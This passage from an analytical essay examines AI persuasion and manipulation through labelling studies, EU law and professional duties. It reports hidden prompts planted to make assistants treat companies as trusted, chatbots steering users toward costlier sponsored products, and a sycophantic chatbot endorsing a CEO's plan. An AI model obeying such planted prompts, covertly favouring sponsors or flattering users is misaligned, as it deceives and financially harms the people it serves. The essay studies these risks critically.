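The choices were hypothetical, and people may be more careful with their own money. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Cheung, 2026), participants made a donation decision with consequences after talking to a chatbot, talking to a person or getting no advice. Participants found the chatbots more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but donations didn't differ between the groups, so people can find an adviser convincing without changing what they do. This is compatible with the result for advisers with a hidden aim, since an adviser that isn't pushing for a particular choice may leave the average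 donation unchanged.

Hidden aims also occur outside the laboratory. Computing's *'Summarise with AI' can secretly sway recommendations, researchers warn* reports that Microsoft found more than 50 hidden prompts linked to 31 organisations over 60 days. Some such prompts tell a user's assistant to treat a particular company as trusted, which could bias its later recommendations. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested models in situations where a company's interests conflict with the user's. Most of the models put the company first in many of them. In 83% of cases, Grok 4.1 Fast recommended a sponsored product that cost almost twice as much.

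### Labels and hiddenness

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos et al., 2025) tested an obvious remedy for people who dislike hidden influence: telling them that an AI wrote the text. Participants read AI-written messages about public policies. Some were told that an AI had written the message, others that a human expert had, and the rest saw no label. The messages moved people's views by 9.74 percentage points on average. Although 94.6% of the participants who saw a label believed it, the labels made no significant difference to how far people's views moved, how accurate they thought the message was or whether they meant to share it.

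Other studies seem to disagree. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment in which people judged arguments labelled as AI-written to be less persuasive than identical arguments labelled as human. In another, people preferred vaccine messages without an AI label. In a third, people thought an adviser less competent once they knew it was an AI, but were just as willing to use its advice. Part of the disagreement may come from what the researchers measured, because a label seems to lower people's opinion of a source more readily than it reduces the source's influence on them.

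An older experiment found something similar with behaviour. VentureBeat's *AI can persuade people to make ethically questionable decisions, study finds* reports that people followed advice to lie for profit even when they knew it came from an AI.

These results don't refute the hidden-influence account, which is about whether an influence is manipulation, not how strong it is. A label could turn manipulation into persuasion without changing how far people's views move. But the label in these experiments identified only the author. A manager who knows that software wrote the summary still doesn't know about the vendor's instruction or the invented motive.

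Even disclosing the aim may not help much. People told that a chatbot would try to talk them out of a conspiracy theory changed their minds about as much as those who weren't told, and warnings about a biased writing assistant had no effect. The first result is easy to accept, because the chatbot's evidence was good and knowing its aim was no reason to ignore it. The second is more troubling. If people know about an influence and still can't correct for it, they aren't weighing it the way Susser and colleagues suppose.

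### What European law prohibits

The EU's AI Act has banned some manipulative AI systems since February 2025. Article 5(1)(a) applies only if all of these conditions hold:

- The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
- Its aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- As a result, someone makes a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made.
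- The decision causes significant harm to that person or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

Under the European Commission's non-binding guidelines on the ban, a system can manipulate people without anyone intending it, for example because it learned manipulative techniques from its training data. This is closer to Klenk's view than to Noggle's. The guidelines allow lawful persuasion that is open and respects people's autonomy. They also suggest that the ban may not cover a chatbot's accidental falsehoods if the provider has warned users about them, so it would probably not cover the invented motive.

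EU consumer law has a lower threshold. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive prohibits a business from misleading consumers if this is likely to make the average consumer take a *transactional decision* they wouldn't otherwise have taken. Such decisions include whether to buy, pay for or keep a product, and on what terms, and the EU's Court of Justice has extended the concept to closely related steps such as entering a shop. Nobody has to prove significant harm or an intention to mislead, and a business can break the rule even with accurate information if its overall presentation deceives people.

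A shop that published summaries like those in the product experiment would probably fail this test, because the summaries turned neutral or critical reviews into favourable ones and made people much more willing to buy. The Directive could also apply to a business whose chatbot secretly promoted an overpriced fitness tracker. The AI Act might not, because wasting money on a tracker is unlikely to count as significant harm. Steering people towards a weight-loss drug that doesn't exist is a stronger case under either law.

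Many of the gradual shifts that researchers have measured, or that arithmetic predicts, seem to fall below both thresholds.

| Shift | AI Act | Consumer law |
|---|---|---|
| A summary raises a candidate's score from 7 to 9 | No decision changes | The manager isn't acting as a consumer |
| Software raises every candidate's score by 0.2 | Few decisions change, and harm to any one person is hard to prove | The manager isn't acting as a consumer |
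| Covert remarks move political opinion by 1 point in eight weeks | Few if any decisions change, with no clear harm | An opinion isn't a transaction |
| A favourable summary makes shoppers willing to pay 4.5% more | The harm is probably too small | Depends on whether the average consumer would decide differently |

The last row shows that the legal test can miss small shifts that change many decisions. Suppose shoppers' enthusiasm for a product follows the same bell curve as the candidates' scores did, and everyone above 55 buys it. A two-point rise again changes about 7% of decisions, so a shop with a million visitors would gain about 70,000 sales. The shopper in the middle would move from 50 to 52 and still not buy.

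Courts don't have to reason like this, because the average consumer is a legal standard, not a statistic: someone reasonably well informed, observant and careful. In a 2024 ruling about the Italian lender Compass Banca, the Court of Justice accepted that cognitive biases can impair even this person's decisions. That makes it easier to challenge a slanted presentation, but a court would still need evidence that the slant was likely to change a decision.

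The AI Act could also apply to some cumulative effects, since it covers distorting the behaviour of a group and its recitals mention harm that builds up over time. A regulator could try to use it against software that slightly disadvantages thousands of candidates. The regulator would still have to show that the software used a prohibited technique, and consistently describing short jobs unfavourably may not be one.

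### The duty to judge independently

Some professions fill part of this gap by putting a duty on the reader. British company law requires directors to exercise independent judgement. The American Bar Association's model rules require the same of lawyers, and under its 2024 opinion on generative AI, lawyers should verify or review a model's output to a degree that suits the task. Guidance for judges in England and Wales makes them personally responsible for whatever they issue in their name.

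These duties all allow professionals to take advice. A director can rely on an accountant and a judge can be persuaded by counsel, provided they consider what they have read and decide for themselves. Whether a professional has met the duty therefore doesn't depend on whether anyone manipulated them or how much a text changed their view. A lawyer who copies a draft without reading it has failed in the duty even if the draft is sound, but a lawyer can change their mind after checking a draft and still meet it.

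HKU Business School's *AI Sycophancy* describes how the chief executive of the games company Krafton kept questioning a chatbot until it supported a plan to remove a studio's founders and delay their game. In March 2026 a Delaware court found that the company had made up its reasons for the dismissal afterwards, and ordered it to reinstate the founder who had run the studio. HKU Business School attributes the loss to trusting AI advice too readily. But a company that invents reasons for a dismissal would face legal trouble whoever had advised it, so the case is weak evidence that courts will enforce a general duty to question AI.

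It is also hard for outsiders to check whether someone has met a duty of independent judgement. The analysts in the coin-flip trial gave fluent reasons for their choices and mostly thought of the recommendation as their own, so they might well have satisfied a professional body that asked only for reasons. The body would have learned more by asking for the strongest argument against each choice, because the agent had seldom supplied one.
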